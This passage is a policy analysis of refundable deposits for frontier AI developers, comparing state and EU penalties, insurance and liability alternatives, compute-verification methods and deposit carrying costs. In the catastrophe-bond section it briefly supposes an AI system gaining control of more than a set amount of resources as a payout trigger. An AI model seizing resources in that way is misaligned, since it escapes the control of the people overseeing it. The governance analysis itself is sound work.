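| Rules | Whom they cover | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Only those with yearly revenue above $500 million face the fines. | $1 million per violation |
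| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The same models and the same revenue threshold | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for those presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10^25 operations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Companies that choose to join | None |

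Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the country's first frontier safety law. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains that a large developer can be liable for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement or departing from its own safety framework. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act lists the same failures and rules out private lawsuits under the Act. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the Act's effective date.

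Legislators in both states considered higher penalties and lowered them. Amendments in California cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. New York originally passed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Developers that these two states can fine are unlikely to be judgment-proof, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer large enough to owe it. But the fine is too small. With p at one half, it deters gains of up to $500,000, so a developer that saves $10 million by skipping an evaluation still comes out far ahead. Replacing the fine with a $1 million deposit would not change this. A $200 million deposit would deter much more, but so would a $200 million fine, which almost all of these developers could pay.

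The revenue threshold makes deposits even harder to justify. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue has some duties under both laws, but the clauses on fines mention only large developers. A deposit law with the same threshold would exempt the firms for which a deposit does more than a fine, while one without it would require a large upfront payment from firms that legislators chose to regulate lightly.

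European fines rise with a company's turnover. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could owe $600 million, three times the deposit in the example, without having paid anything in advance. A start-up with no revenue could owe up to €15 million, an amount that most firms able to pay for a frontier training run could afford.

The White House accord is voluntary, so it would need some other source of pressure. David Sacks, a member of a new White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could supply it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Under this idea, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover a company's directors and officers if the company had reported a safety problem internally under the accord. That would personally expose the executives who make the decisions.

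A large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay an assessment fee, which covers its share of the regulator's costs, before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The state could require a deposit at the same point.

### Collecting without a lawsuit

Under the RAISE Act, the attorney general has to bring a civil action to recover a penalty, whereas with a deposit the developer has to go to court to get its money back. This matters if courts handle such disputes poorly. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) argue in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that courts are slow and ill-equipped to deal with frontier AI, and that most liability cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

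A deposit takes away the developer's reward for dragging out a case. If a developer's cost of capital is 10% a year, delaying a $200 million fine for three years reduces its cost to about $150 million in today's money, unless the court adds interest. If the regulator can keep a deposit frozen until the case ends, the developer gains nothing by waiting. The regulator would still have to prove a violation. The developer would be entitled to a hearing, and would surely appeal if it stood to lose $200 million. The regulator might then have no reason to hurry, so the law would need to set a deadline for its decision.

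Holding the money also helps when the developer goes bankrupt or is out of reach. A regulator collecting a fine from a bankrupt firm usually has to wait behind lenders that took the firm's chips as collateral. Even a rich foreign developer can be effectively judgment-proof if it keeps all its assets abroad.

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan object that earlier writers used "judgment-proof" both for people who can't pay and for people who escape detection, and propose separating the two. A deposit helps with the first problem by raising the amount a regulator can collect once it has proved its case, but it doesn't help the regulator find violations.

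All developers would bear the cost of this security, including honest ones and those that would have paid a fine anyway. If five incumbents each post $200 million, the regulator ties up $1 billion to protect itself against a default that is unlikely for any of them. Exempting companies whose accounts show that they can pay would make the scheme much cheaper overall. But then only the poorer firms would have to post deposits, and an incumbent could compete with them while keeping its own cash free.

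### Paying for harm and punishing a broken rule

The disasters people fear from AI would cost far more than any developer could deposit. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares them with Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A $200 million deposit would cover 0.16% of the Katrina damage, which is 31 times the price of the 100,000-chip cluster used to calculate the deposit. SB 53's damage threshold for catastrophic risk is much lower, at $1 billion (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025), but that is still five times the deposit.

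Insurers can promise much more than they hold because they don't expect every customer to claim at once. Trout puts the spare capital behind American property and casualty insurance at about $1.1 trillion and roughly estimates that it supports $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover. A deposit covers only its own amount, so ten developers that each had to guarantee $20 billion would need to hand over $200 billion, although probably at most one of them would cause a disaster.

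A deposit can prevent harm without being large enough to pay for it. In an example from Shavell's 2005 paper, an accident would cause harm of 100, and a precaution that costs 2.49 lowers the accident's probability from 15% to 10%. The precaution is worthwhile because it reduces expected harm by 5.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes. Taking the precaution cuts the expected liability of a firm with assets of 50 by 2.5, just enough to make it worthwhile. A firm with assets of 20 saves only 1, so it doesn't take the precaution. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it skipped the precaution. The firm with assets of 20 then expects to lose 3 (15% of 20) if it skips the precaution and nothing if it complies, so it complies. Poor firms respond better to the negligence rule because complying removes their whole liability rather than making it a little less likely.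 Forfeiting a deposit for breaking a rule works in the same way.

A deposit has a further advantage over both kinds of liability, since a regulator can take it before anything has gone wrong. Suppose that skipping a $10 million evaluation raises the chance of a $100 billion accident by one in a thousand. The evaluation is well worth running, because skipping it adds $100 million in expected harm. But a developer with $5 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected liability rises by only $5 million and it skips the evaluation. If inspectors would catch the omission half the time, a deposit of $20 million, one five-thousandth of the possible damage, is enough to make the developer run the evaluation.

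This only works for precautions that the regulator has thought to require. Shavell makes the same point about safety regulation and adds that it leaves firms too willing to take up risky activities, because a firm that follows the rules doesn't pay for the remaining danger. A developer that passes every required test and still causes a disaster would get its deposit back, at least under a rule that punishes only violations. Friedman expects rules on AI to go out of date quickly. Someone therefore still has to pay for harm, and there are several proposals for arranging this.

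### Other ways to put developers' money at stake

The proposals differ in what makes a developer lose money and in how much it has to find beforehand.

| Instrument | Paid beforehand | What costs the developer more | Who probably bears most of the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit | The full sum | Breaking a rule | Firms with little spare cash |
| Strict liability | Nothing | Causing a catastrophe | Developers rich enough to pay |
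| Shared residual liability | Nothing | A catastrophe that another developer can't pay for | Solvent developers with large AI businesses |
| Mutual insurance | Contributions from members | A worse risk rating, or large claims by other members | Members that are safer than their rating suggests |
| Catastrophe bond | A yearly payment to investors | A worse safety rating | Firms whose risks investors can't judge |
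| Government indemnification | A fee for each training run | A higher estimate of the risk | Firms that train the largest models |

**Strict liability** places the smallest burden on a new firm. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill that would make the developer of a frontier model pay for any catastrophe the model causes, even if victims cannot prove a defect. The threshold for a frontier model is again 10^26 operations. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could bring their own lawsuits, and a developer that releases a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable harm from modified versions.

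The bill would exempt companies that only use or distribute the models, and void contracts that shift liability to them. But none of its key provisions requires a developer to show that it could pay. If several companies helped to develop the model, victims could recover everything from the richest of them. If a start-up developed it alone, victims might get very little, and the start-up would have less reason to be careful than a rich competitor. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, the competing proposals in Congress are unlikely to advance in the near term, and who should bear liability for frontier AI remains unresolved.

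Under **shared residual liability**, which Friedman proposes, if a developer caused more damage than it could pay for, all the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Each would owe a share based on its estimated riskiness, using a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. To keep developers from taking risks at each other's expense, Friedman would normally make the responsible firm exhaust its own means before the others pay. He would allow exceptions, for instance if the firm was close to an important safety breakthrough.

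He expects developers to watch each other more closely as a result, share safety tools and agree on common practices. This is plausible, and nobody would need to tie up cash. But incumbents would also guarantee the debts of every poorly funded newcomer, which gives them a good reason to keep newcomers out. Friedman's suggested antitrust exemption for safety agreements between developers might give them the means to do so. The industry's combined wealth also could not cover a loss of $16 trillion.

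**Compulsory insurance** would be easier on entrants than a deposit, if they could buy it. In another of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100. A third of potential participants would gain 15 from it, which is more than the expected harm of 10, and the rest would gain only 5. If the state can only require a minimum level of assets, the best minimum is 50, because anyone with less would face an expected liability below 5 and would take part even for a gain of 5. But this minimum also keeps out people with assets of 20 or 30 who would gain 15. Full insurance costs 10, so anyone with assets of at least 10 can afford it, and only those who would gain 15 find it worth buying.

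The example assumes that precautions don't affect the risk. When they do, an insurer that can observe them will reward careful firms by charging them less. If the insurer can't observe them, the insured firm has less reason to take care, and Shavell shows that an asset requirement may then be better. This is a serious worry because frontier developers know much more about their models than any insurer does. Insurance against forfeiture would undo a deposit's incentive in the same way, so a regulator should probably prohibit it, much as the law already prevents people from insuring against criminal fines and some civil penalties.

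Developers can't currently buy enough cover. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, sells a policy that covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers want billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Ordinary policies are also covering less. A review cited by Bloomberg Law found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in commercial liability filings by mid-2026. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways in which AI could cause losses to accumulate across different kinds of insurance. This is a problem for insurers because they rely on their customers not all claiming at once.

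A mutual insurer, which its customers own, could cover the risk if commercial insurers won't. Trout's 2025 paper recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally through a single specialised mutual. The proposed law would also bar developers from meeting the requirement with a captive, an insurer owned by the developer it covers. Trout, Kvist and Dattani's 2026 article proposes that the mutual enforce safety standards, organise peer reviews of incidents and pool money for safety research.

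In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite an old precedent, the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. The mutual encouraged people to build in brick and improved the city's firefighting equipment. Trout and Kvist have a commercial interest in AI insurance, since Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and Kvist co-founded it, but the paper's argument doesn't depend on that.

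The members of a mutual would have both the expertise to assess each other's safety work and a financial reason to do it well. But a new firm would have to join on terms set by its competitors. If a law required developers to join, it would also have to require the mutual to admit them. For losses too big for any mutual, *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a system with compulsory private insurance at the bottom, an industry pool for recurring losses in the middle and federal reinsurance for the rarest and largest disasters.

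Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from investors. The AI Frontiers proposal puts their price at 10% to 14% of the cover each year, assuming that investors lose 2% of their money in an average year and want another four to six times that amount for taking on such an uncertain risk. A developer that needed $100 million of cover would pay $10 million to $14 million a year, which is much easier for a young firm to find than a $100 million deposit. But the firm never gets these payments back, and after seven to ten years they add up to as much as the deposit.

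The market would start small. AI Frontiers estimates that if five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most half the damage threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The cover might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Deciding when investors should lose their money would also be hard. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources, is quicker to establish but may not coincide with real harm. Using total losses across the industry avoids arguments about blame but weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

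AI risk bonds, a related design, target the misbehaviour of present-day systems and would let each developer define the event that triggers a payout. Auditors would test the system, and investors would demand a higher return if they thought the definition was weak. Investors would dislike a vague definition, but a very narrow one should suit them because it makes them less likely to lose their money. A narrow definition would leave victims worse off, and they have no part in setting the price.

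Government indemnification comes closest to a deposit per training run. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests that the government should insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers and charge them a compulsory fee before each run above a threshold. The threshold would account for improvements in algorithms as well as computing power, so a developer with efficient methods couldn't easily stay below it.

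The fee would depend on the risk, which the government would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, the government would pay more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Developers would still be tempted to understate the risk, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Trout wants to avoid a mistake made with nuclear power, where the government based indemnity fees on each plant's maximum output, so operators could not lower their fees by running their plants more safely.

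The survey method has had little testing, and nobody has a record of AI disasters to check the experts' estimates against. Even so, the fee would charge a developer for the danger that remains after it has followed every rule, which a refundable deposit can't do. A government could collect both before the same training run, basing the fee on the estimated risk and the deposit on what the developer would gain by breaking the rules.

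## Can violations be detected and judged reliably enough to take the money?

A regulator can take a deposit only after it has found a violation and proved it to someone who has also heard the developer's side. This is much harder for some rules than for others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what developers declare and checking that they are doing nothing they haven't declared. Declarations are much easier to check, because the developer has told the regulator where to look.

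Governments rely mostly on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU, the US and the UK and finds that none has an independent technical way to confirm how much computation a developer used or whether it disclosed every relevant run. The paper also rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

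### Chips on the register

To check a register, an inspector picks entries at random and looks for the chips. This is most reliable against large diversions, which matter most for training. Suppose a developer has registered 100,000 chips and secretly passed 1,000 of them to somebody else. Each randomly chosen chip has a 1% chance of being missing, so an inspector who looks for 300 has a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing (1 − 0.99^300). If only 100 chips are missing, the inspector needs to look for about 3,000 to have the same chance. But a secret three-month run at the 10^26 threshold would take about 32,000 H100s, and if that many were missing, eight checks would be enough.

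One missing chip is weak evidence of a violation, since chips fail and staff lose track of them. Reasonable proof would be that more chips than an agreed limit are still missing after the owner has had a few weeks to find them.

Inspectors also need to know they are looking at the right chip. Jones suggests identifiers that are hard to remove or forge, perhaps using a component that holds a secret key and signs messages with it. Separate components of this kind cost less than a dollar, though this one would have to be built into the AI chip. Inspectors could then query thousands of chips remotely and visit only some of them.

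A signed message shows that a chip exists, but not where it is. One way to locate the chip is to time how long it takes to answer a server in a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. He rates the software version as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research.

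The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports a US bill to require location checks on AI chips, calls the technology proven. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) called the same bill unworkable for the time being. A deposit scheme could work with imperfect location checks, because a suspicious result would only have to trigger an inspection of the building.

Random inspection can't find chips that nobody registered. To find those, the regulator would have to compare the register with manufacturers' production and sales records, which is practical because there are few manufacturers. Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than technology. *Report evaluating an AI chip registration policy*, written before the 2024 election, warned that the US export-control agency was severely underfunded and might be unable to enforce a register.

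### Undeclared training runs

A developer can still use registered chips for a secret run. If it rents them, the cloud company already records the number of chips, the hours and the network connections for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now. A regulator could require cloud companies to report any customer that passes a set fraction of the chip-hours needed for a threshold run. Running 32,000 H100s for three months takes about 70 million chip-hours, so a 10% limit would trigger a report at 7 million. A customer could stay below the limit by using several cloud companies, unless they all reported usage to the same register.

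A developer with its own data centre has no landlord to report it, but its electricity use gives some indication of large-scale training. BLOOM, an earlier language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, and 32,000 H100s at roughly 700 watts each would use about 150 times as much. But climate simulations, or answering customers' questions, can use just as much. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. Software that classifies computing jobs has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work.

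Evidence like this justifies investigating a firm but not taking its deposit. Proof would have to come from job logs, employees or the finished model. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to implement, although their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A regulator could offer employees part of any forfeited deposit. That would raise the chance of detection but also reward false accusations, unless forfeiture required evidence beyond the employee's word.

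A more systematic approach is to make developers account for all their computing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job's chip-hours, code and data, and the person responsible. The company would publish totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. If the logged hours have to match the hours available on the company's chips, the company can hide a run only by logging it as something else.

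Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Even a 6% error is large. 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year, and 6% of that is 7.6 × 10^25, or three quarters of the compute needed for a run at the threshold. Some of the error would come from misclassified research, so a developer couldn't necessarily use all of it for one hidden run.

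Current practice falls well short of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing power, and outside evaluators are to monitor such figures in future. In November 2026 the company announced that it had postponed its next big training run by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only the company's own documents show when the run was due to start, and that nobody outside the company will see it begin.

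### The size of a run

Even for a declared run, the number of operations is an estimate. The usual method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed achieved. With 32,000 H100s running for 92 days, the total is 7.6 × 10^25 operations if that share is 30%, 1.0 × 10^26 if it is 40%, and 1.3 × 10^26 if it is 50%. A regulator that knows exactly how many chips ran and for how long therefore still can't tell whether the run crossed a limit of 10^26.

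A statute that counts operations without specifying a number format treats very different amounts of hardware as equal. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), notes that older chips are usually twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast.

Chips could count their own operations. H100s already have counters, but engineers built them for debugging, and an owner who wanted to cheat could probably tamper with them. Ansari lists tamper-resistant meters among the methods that still need research, and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widely enough used. Even if development had started in April 2026, they would not be in wide enough use before late 2031.

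*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reaches a similar view of rules on data-centre computing in general. It concludes that states can't verify each other's compliance today but could after five years of serious effort. Verification between states is harder than national regulation because a rival state may conceal military secrets and refuse entry, whereas a national regulator can inspect buildings and prosecute people who lie to it.

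In the meantime, a legislature could set the limit in chip-hours, which can be established fairly well from invoices and inspections. This would require conversion rates between types of chip, and an inefficient developer would reach the limit with a weaker model. Alternatively, the legislature could keep the limit in operations and allow forfeiture only if the estimate exceeds the limit even under assumptions that favour the developer.

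### Required safety tests

A rule about tests is easier to enforce if it names the tests and sets a deadline for the developer to hand over the results. Missing the deadline is then a violation in itself. The developer could fake the results, so an auditor would need access to the model to rerun a random sample of the tests. This is much more practical than repeating the training run, and it works as long as the developer can't swap in a different model.

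In principle, hardware could prove that a test took place without revealing the model. Some chips have a protected area that can produce a signed record of what ran inside it. Ansari reports that current versions for AI chips don't cover jobs spread across many chips, so for now they suit small, self-contained checks.

Outside auditors already assess AI companies, but on the companies' terms. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluation organisation METR deep access but had the right to redact non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could disclose that this had happened and describe the gaps. That may be good enough for a public report, but no tribunal could fairly take $200 million on the basis of evidence it wasn't allowed to read. A deposit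 law would have to let the tribunal see everything, in private if necessary.

Judging whether tests were adequate is harder than confirming that they took place. California's SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk practices and lets government bodies verify the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) supports this approach but concludes that the state will need stronger evaluation and assessment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for federal law to require testing, auditing and evaluators embedded in each company. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei's plan would have government agencies or licensed independent organisations examine the models, and a regulator could ban the release of a dangerous one. Licensed auditors would suit a deposit scheme well, especially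 if the regulator assigned them, since a developer that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

### Which rules suit a deposit best

The table runs from the rule that a deposit could enforce best to the one it could enforce worst.

| Rule | How to check it | State of the method in 2026 | What would count as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip is on the register | Random inspection and manufacturers' records | Inspection is usable now; the register needs engineering | More missing chips than the tolerance allows |
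| The developer ran the named tests | A file of results and a rerun of some tests | Usable now if auditors can reach the model | No file by the deadline, or results that the rerun contradicts |
| The developer declared every large run | Cloud records, full accounts of chip-hours, whistleblowers | Good for rented chips, weaker for a developer's own | Logs, witnesses, or a model that no declared run explains |
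| The run stayed under a size limit | Estimates from chips and hours, later meters on chips | Rough estimates only | An estimate above the limit even on generous assumptions |
| The risk assessment was adequate | Expert review | No settled standard | A panel's judgement, which other experts may dispute |

Registration and named tests are easier to enforce because the developer has to produce something, whether a chip or a file, and failing to produce it is the violation. To enforce a ban on secret runs, the regulator has to find something the developer is hiding. Legislators can make part of that ban easier to enforce by requiring complete logs and making developers forfeit money for gaps in them. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about treaties, where refusing to cooperate can count as a procedural violation even if nobody proves the reason for the refusal.

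### What a compute threshold misses

Even if violations were detected and judged perfectly, a deposit tied to a compute threshold could leave out powerful models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, revealed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN notes that the company later clarified that this figure includes training after the initial stage. Nesov observes that the largest Claude models may still have used more. Even so, a deposit due only above 10^26 operations would have missed most of that year's releases from a leading developer.

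One reason is that better algorithms let a developer get more capability from each operation. Ansari also lists loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can fine-tune an existing model with a small amount of extra computation, transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, enlarge a model after its first training run, or let the finished model compute for longer before it answers. Adding fine-tuning to the original total, as the FRONTIER Act would, closes part of this gap but doesn't address computation at the time of use.

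The simplest remedy is a lower threshold. In the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company has recommended 10^25 FLOPs since June 2026. He argues that relying on 10^26 meant the rules did not cover an incident this year involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He also expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because he believes it trains more efficiently. Reaching 10^25 in three months takes about 3,200 H100s, which cost roughly $130 million. David Sacks objects that the lower threshold would raise costs for smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

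Another option is to measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the initial stage of training. Kaplan replies that reinforcement learning, which comes later, can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, less than o1. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o1.

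Kaplan prefers a mixture of measures that includes tests of the finished model. Those tests come too late for a deposit that is due before training starts, but a regulator could use test results from the developer's previous models instead. Once one of those models scored above a set level, the developer would owe a deposit before any later run above a much lower compute threshold. A new developer could still train its first powerful model without paying a deposit, but it would have to pay one before training its second.

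### Who holds the money and who decides

If the regulator keeps forfeited deposits, it has a reason to find violations where there are none, and to prioritize cases with large deposits over cases with dangerous conduct. One forfeiture of $200 million could exceed the annual budget of a small agency. Courts have long distrusted such arrangements. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the mayor who tried the case received a fee only if he convicted.

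Separating the investigator from the judge, and both from the money, would be safer. A bank or public treasury could hold the deposits in a separate account and pay them out only on a final order. Forfeited money could go into general government revenue, where it would be too small to influence anybody's decisions. Jones's international organisation would have no treasury above it, so its founding rules would have to specify another recipient. Sharing the money among compliant companies would encourage them to report violations, but it would also give them a reason to accuse their rivals.

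Smaller sums can distort behaviour too. If the holder keeps the interest on a deposit during a dispute, it gains from delay, so the interest should go to whoever wins. An organisation that could keep unclaimed refunds would also benefit from making them hard to claim.

The regulator's investigators could bring the case to an independent panel of judges and technical experts, which would decide it. The developer would see the evidence and could answer it, and either side could appeal to a court. The deposit would stay frozen until the appeal ended. Legislators would also have to decide whether the developer may start another training run in the meantime. Allowing this after the developer pays a second deposit seems fair, since it may win its appeal, but a firm without the cash would still have to wait.

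The panel also needs a standard of proof. A strict standard protects honest firms but lets more violators keep their money. The standard could vary by rule. A firm might lose a small fixed sum almost automatically for a missing file, while taking its whole deposit would require strong evidence of deliberate evasion. Jones suggests a similar distinction between accidents and evasion for fines.

### What vague rules cost honest firms

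Suppose a rule requires an "adequate" risk assessment and experts disagree about what that means. Developers carry out 100 training runs and break the rule in five of them. A panel finds a violation in 40% of the runs that broke the rule and in 10% of the runs that complied. On average, it takes two deposits for real violations and 9.5 for runs that complied, so more than four in five forfeitures are mistakes.

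If the rule instead names the tests, and the error rate for honest developers falls to 1%, about one in three forfeitures is a mistake, and an honest developer's expected loss falls by nine tenths. The developer must count that loss as a cost of training, like electricity. It may also spend money on paperwork that impresses the panel without making the model safer, or avoid useful research whose legal status is unclear.

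Dean and Larsen concede that they can't crisply define research that improves capabilities. Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for such research during the first 14 days, with an exemption for safety work, but Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work is exempt. If a deposit depended on that promise, the company and the regulator could disagree in good faith about whether an experiment violated it.

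An advance ruling would help. The developer would submit its test plan before the run, and the regulator would have a month to object. A developer that followed the approved plan couldn't lose its deposit over the choice of tests unless it had withheld important facts. The general duty would stay flexible, but for risks that nobody foresaw, the regulator could take the deposit only if the developer had disobeyed an order to run a specific extra test.

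### Rented chips, subsidiaries and other countries

When chips are rented, their owner is not the firm that decides what to train. The natural remedy is to record rentals as well as sales, as Jones proposes, and to make cloud companies check who their customers are. A US executive order imposed such checks for foreign customers in 2023, but another order revoked it in January 2025. With these records, the regulator could take the deposit of the company that controlled the training run, and take the cloud company's only if it had ignored obvious warnings. Most of this is feasible inside one country, but a cloud company abroad has no duty to report, and a developer could move its work there.

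A developer could also divide a run between several **subsidiaries** so that each stays below the threshold. Or it could place a risky project in a subsidiary that owns nothing except its deposit, much as some oil companies have transferred old wells to weaker firms. Lawmakers can require regulators to add together the computing of all companies under common control, and can make the parent liable for restoring the deposit, but regulators would need to know who controls whom. Jones would make buyers declare their true owners, but a buyer can lie. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the dominant maker of advanced chips.

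**Countries outside the scheme** are the hardest case. Chips that end up there would still carry a deposit if manufacturers paid it, but the deposit may be too small to deter smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were diverted to China in 2024. A 5% deposit on them would have totaled $250 million to $350 million, or around $2,000 per chip. A buyer willing to deal with smugglers would probably treat the lost refund as a modest price increase.

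A country can also require a deposit before anyone sells access to a frontier model there, wherever the model was trained. Foreign developers that want customers in that country would then have to pay the deposit and accept inspections. This gives a country with a large market considerable influence over commercial developers. It gives the country no influence over a military project, or over a foreign developer that gives its model away and keeps no assets there.

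## What would a deposit cost an AI developer?

A developer that follows the rules loses only the use of its deposit, but it may have to borrow more or sell more shares until the money comes back. The carrying cost is the value of this loss in today's money. It depends on how long the holder keeps the deposit, any interest the holder pays, and the developer's cost of capital (r), the yearly return its lenders and shareholders expect.

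### Calculating the carrying cost

If r is 8%, a dollar that arrives in a year is worth 1/1.08 dollars today, or about 93 cents. Suppose the holder repays a deposit D in n equal yearly payments without interest, starting after one year. Each payment is D/n, and the payment in year t is worth (D/n)/(1 + r)^t today. All n payments together are worth (D/n) × (1 − (1 + r)^−n)/r. Subtracting this from D gives the carrying cost:

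D × [1 − (1 − (1 + r)^−n)/(nr)]

For the $200 million deposit on 100,000 chips, the developer gets five refunds of $40 million each. At a discount rate of 8%, these are worth $37.0 million, $34.3 million, $31.8 million, $29.4 million and $27.2 million today, or $159.7 million in total. The carrying cost is therefore about $40 million, which is 1.0% of the chips' $4 billion price. At 25%, a rate that a start-up's investors might expect, the refunds are worth about $108 million and the carrying cost is about $92 million, or 2.3% of the price.

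Interest on the deposit narrows the gap between what the developer pays in and what the refunds are worth. If the holder pays an annual rate i on the money it still holds, the carrying cost falls to (1 − i/r) times what it would be without interest. A government could pay its own borrowing rate at little or no loss. The German news report *Meta Anleihe* (2026) describes a Meta bond that paid 5.85%, which was 1.10 percentage points more than US government debt. This suggests that the US government could borrow for five years at about 4.75% in early November 2026.

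With interest at 4.75%, the carrying cost falls from $40 million to $16 million for the developer with an 8% cost of capital, but only from $92 million to $75 million for the start-up, whose cost of capital is 25%. The start-up's disadvantage therefore grows slightly, from $52 million to $58 million.

The carrying cost grows in proportion to the deposit. If the deposit equalled the full price of the chips and earned no interest, the carrying cost would be about $806 million at 8% and $1.85 billion at 25%. The developer would also need $8 billion in cash to buy $4 billion of chips.

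A deposit per training run would probably be refunded in one payment, so its carrying cost is D × [1 − 1/(1 + r)^T], where T is the number of years until the refund. If a run takes three months and the regulator refunds the deposit a year later, a $200 million deposit costs $18 million when r is 8% and $49 million when r is 25%. That is about half the cost under the five-year schedule, but the developer pays it again for each run.

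### What the chips cost

The $40,000 price used so far is too high for an H100. According to the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch's own estimates are higher, at around $31,000 for 2023. But $40,000 is about right for the newer GB200 and GB300. Tom's Hardware reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of $55,000 for Nvidia's next chip, Rubin.

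| Chip | Price | 5% deposit | Carrying cost at 8% | Carrying cost at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $25,000 | $1,250 | $252 | $578 |
| GB200 | $33,000 to $42,000 | $1,650 to $2,100 | $332 to $423 | $763 to $970 |
| GB300 | $38,000 to $49,000 | $1,900 to $2,450 | $383 to $494 | $878 to $1,132 |
| Rubin | $55,000 | $2,750 | $554 | $1,271 |

Large buyers mostly get these newer chips in racks that hold 72 of them, along with processors, memory and networking. Morgan Stanley puts a Rubin rack at $7.8 million, or about $108,000 per chip. A law that set the deposit at 5% of the cost would have to specify whether the cost is that of the chip alone or the whole rack, because using the rack price almost doubles the deposit per chip.

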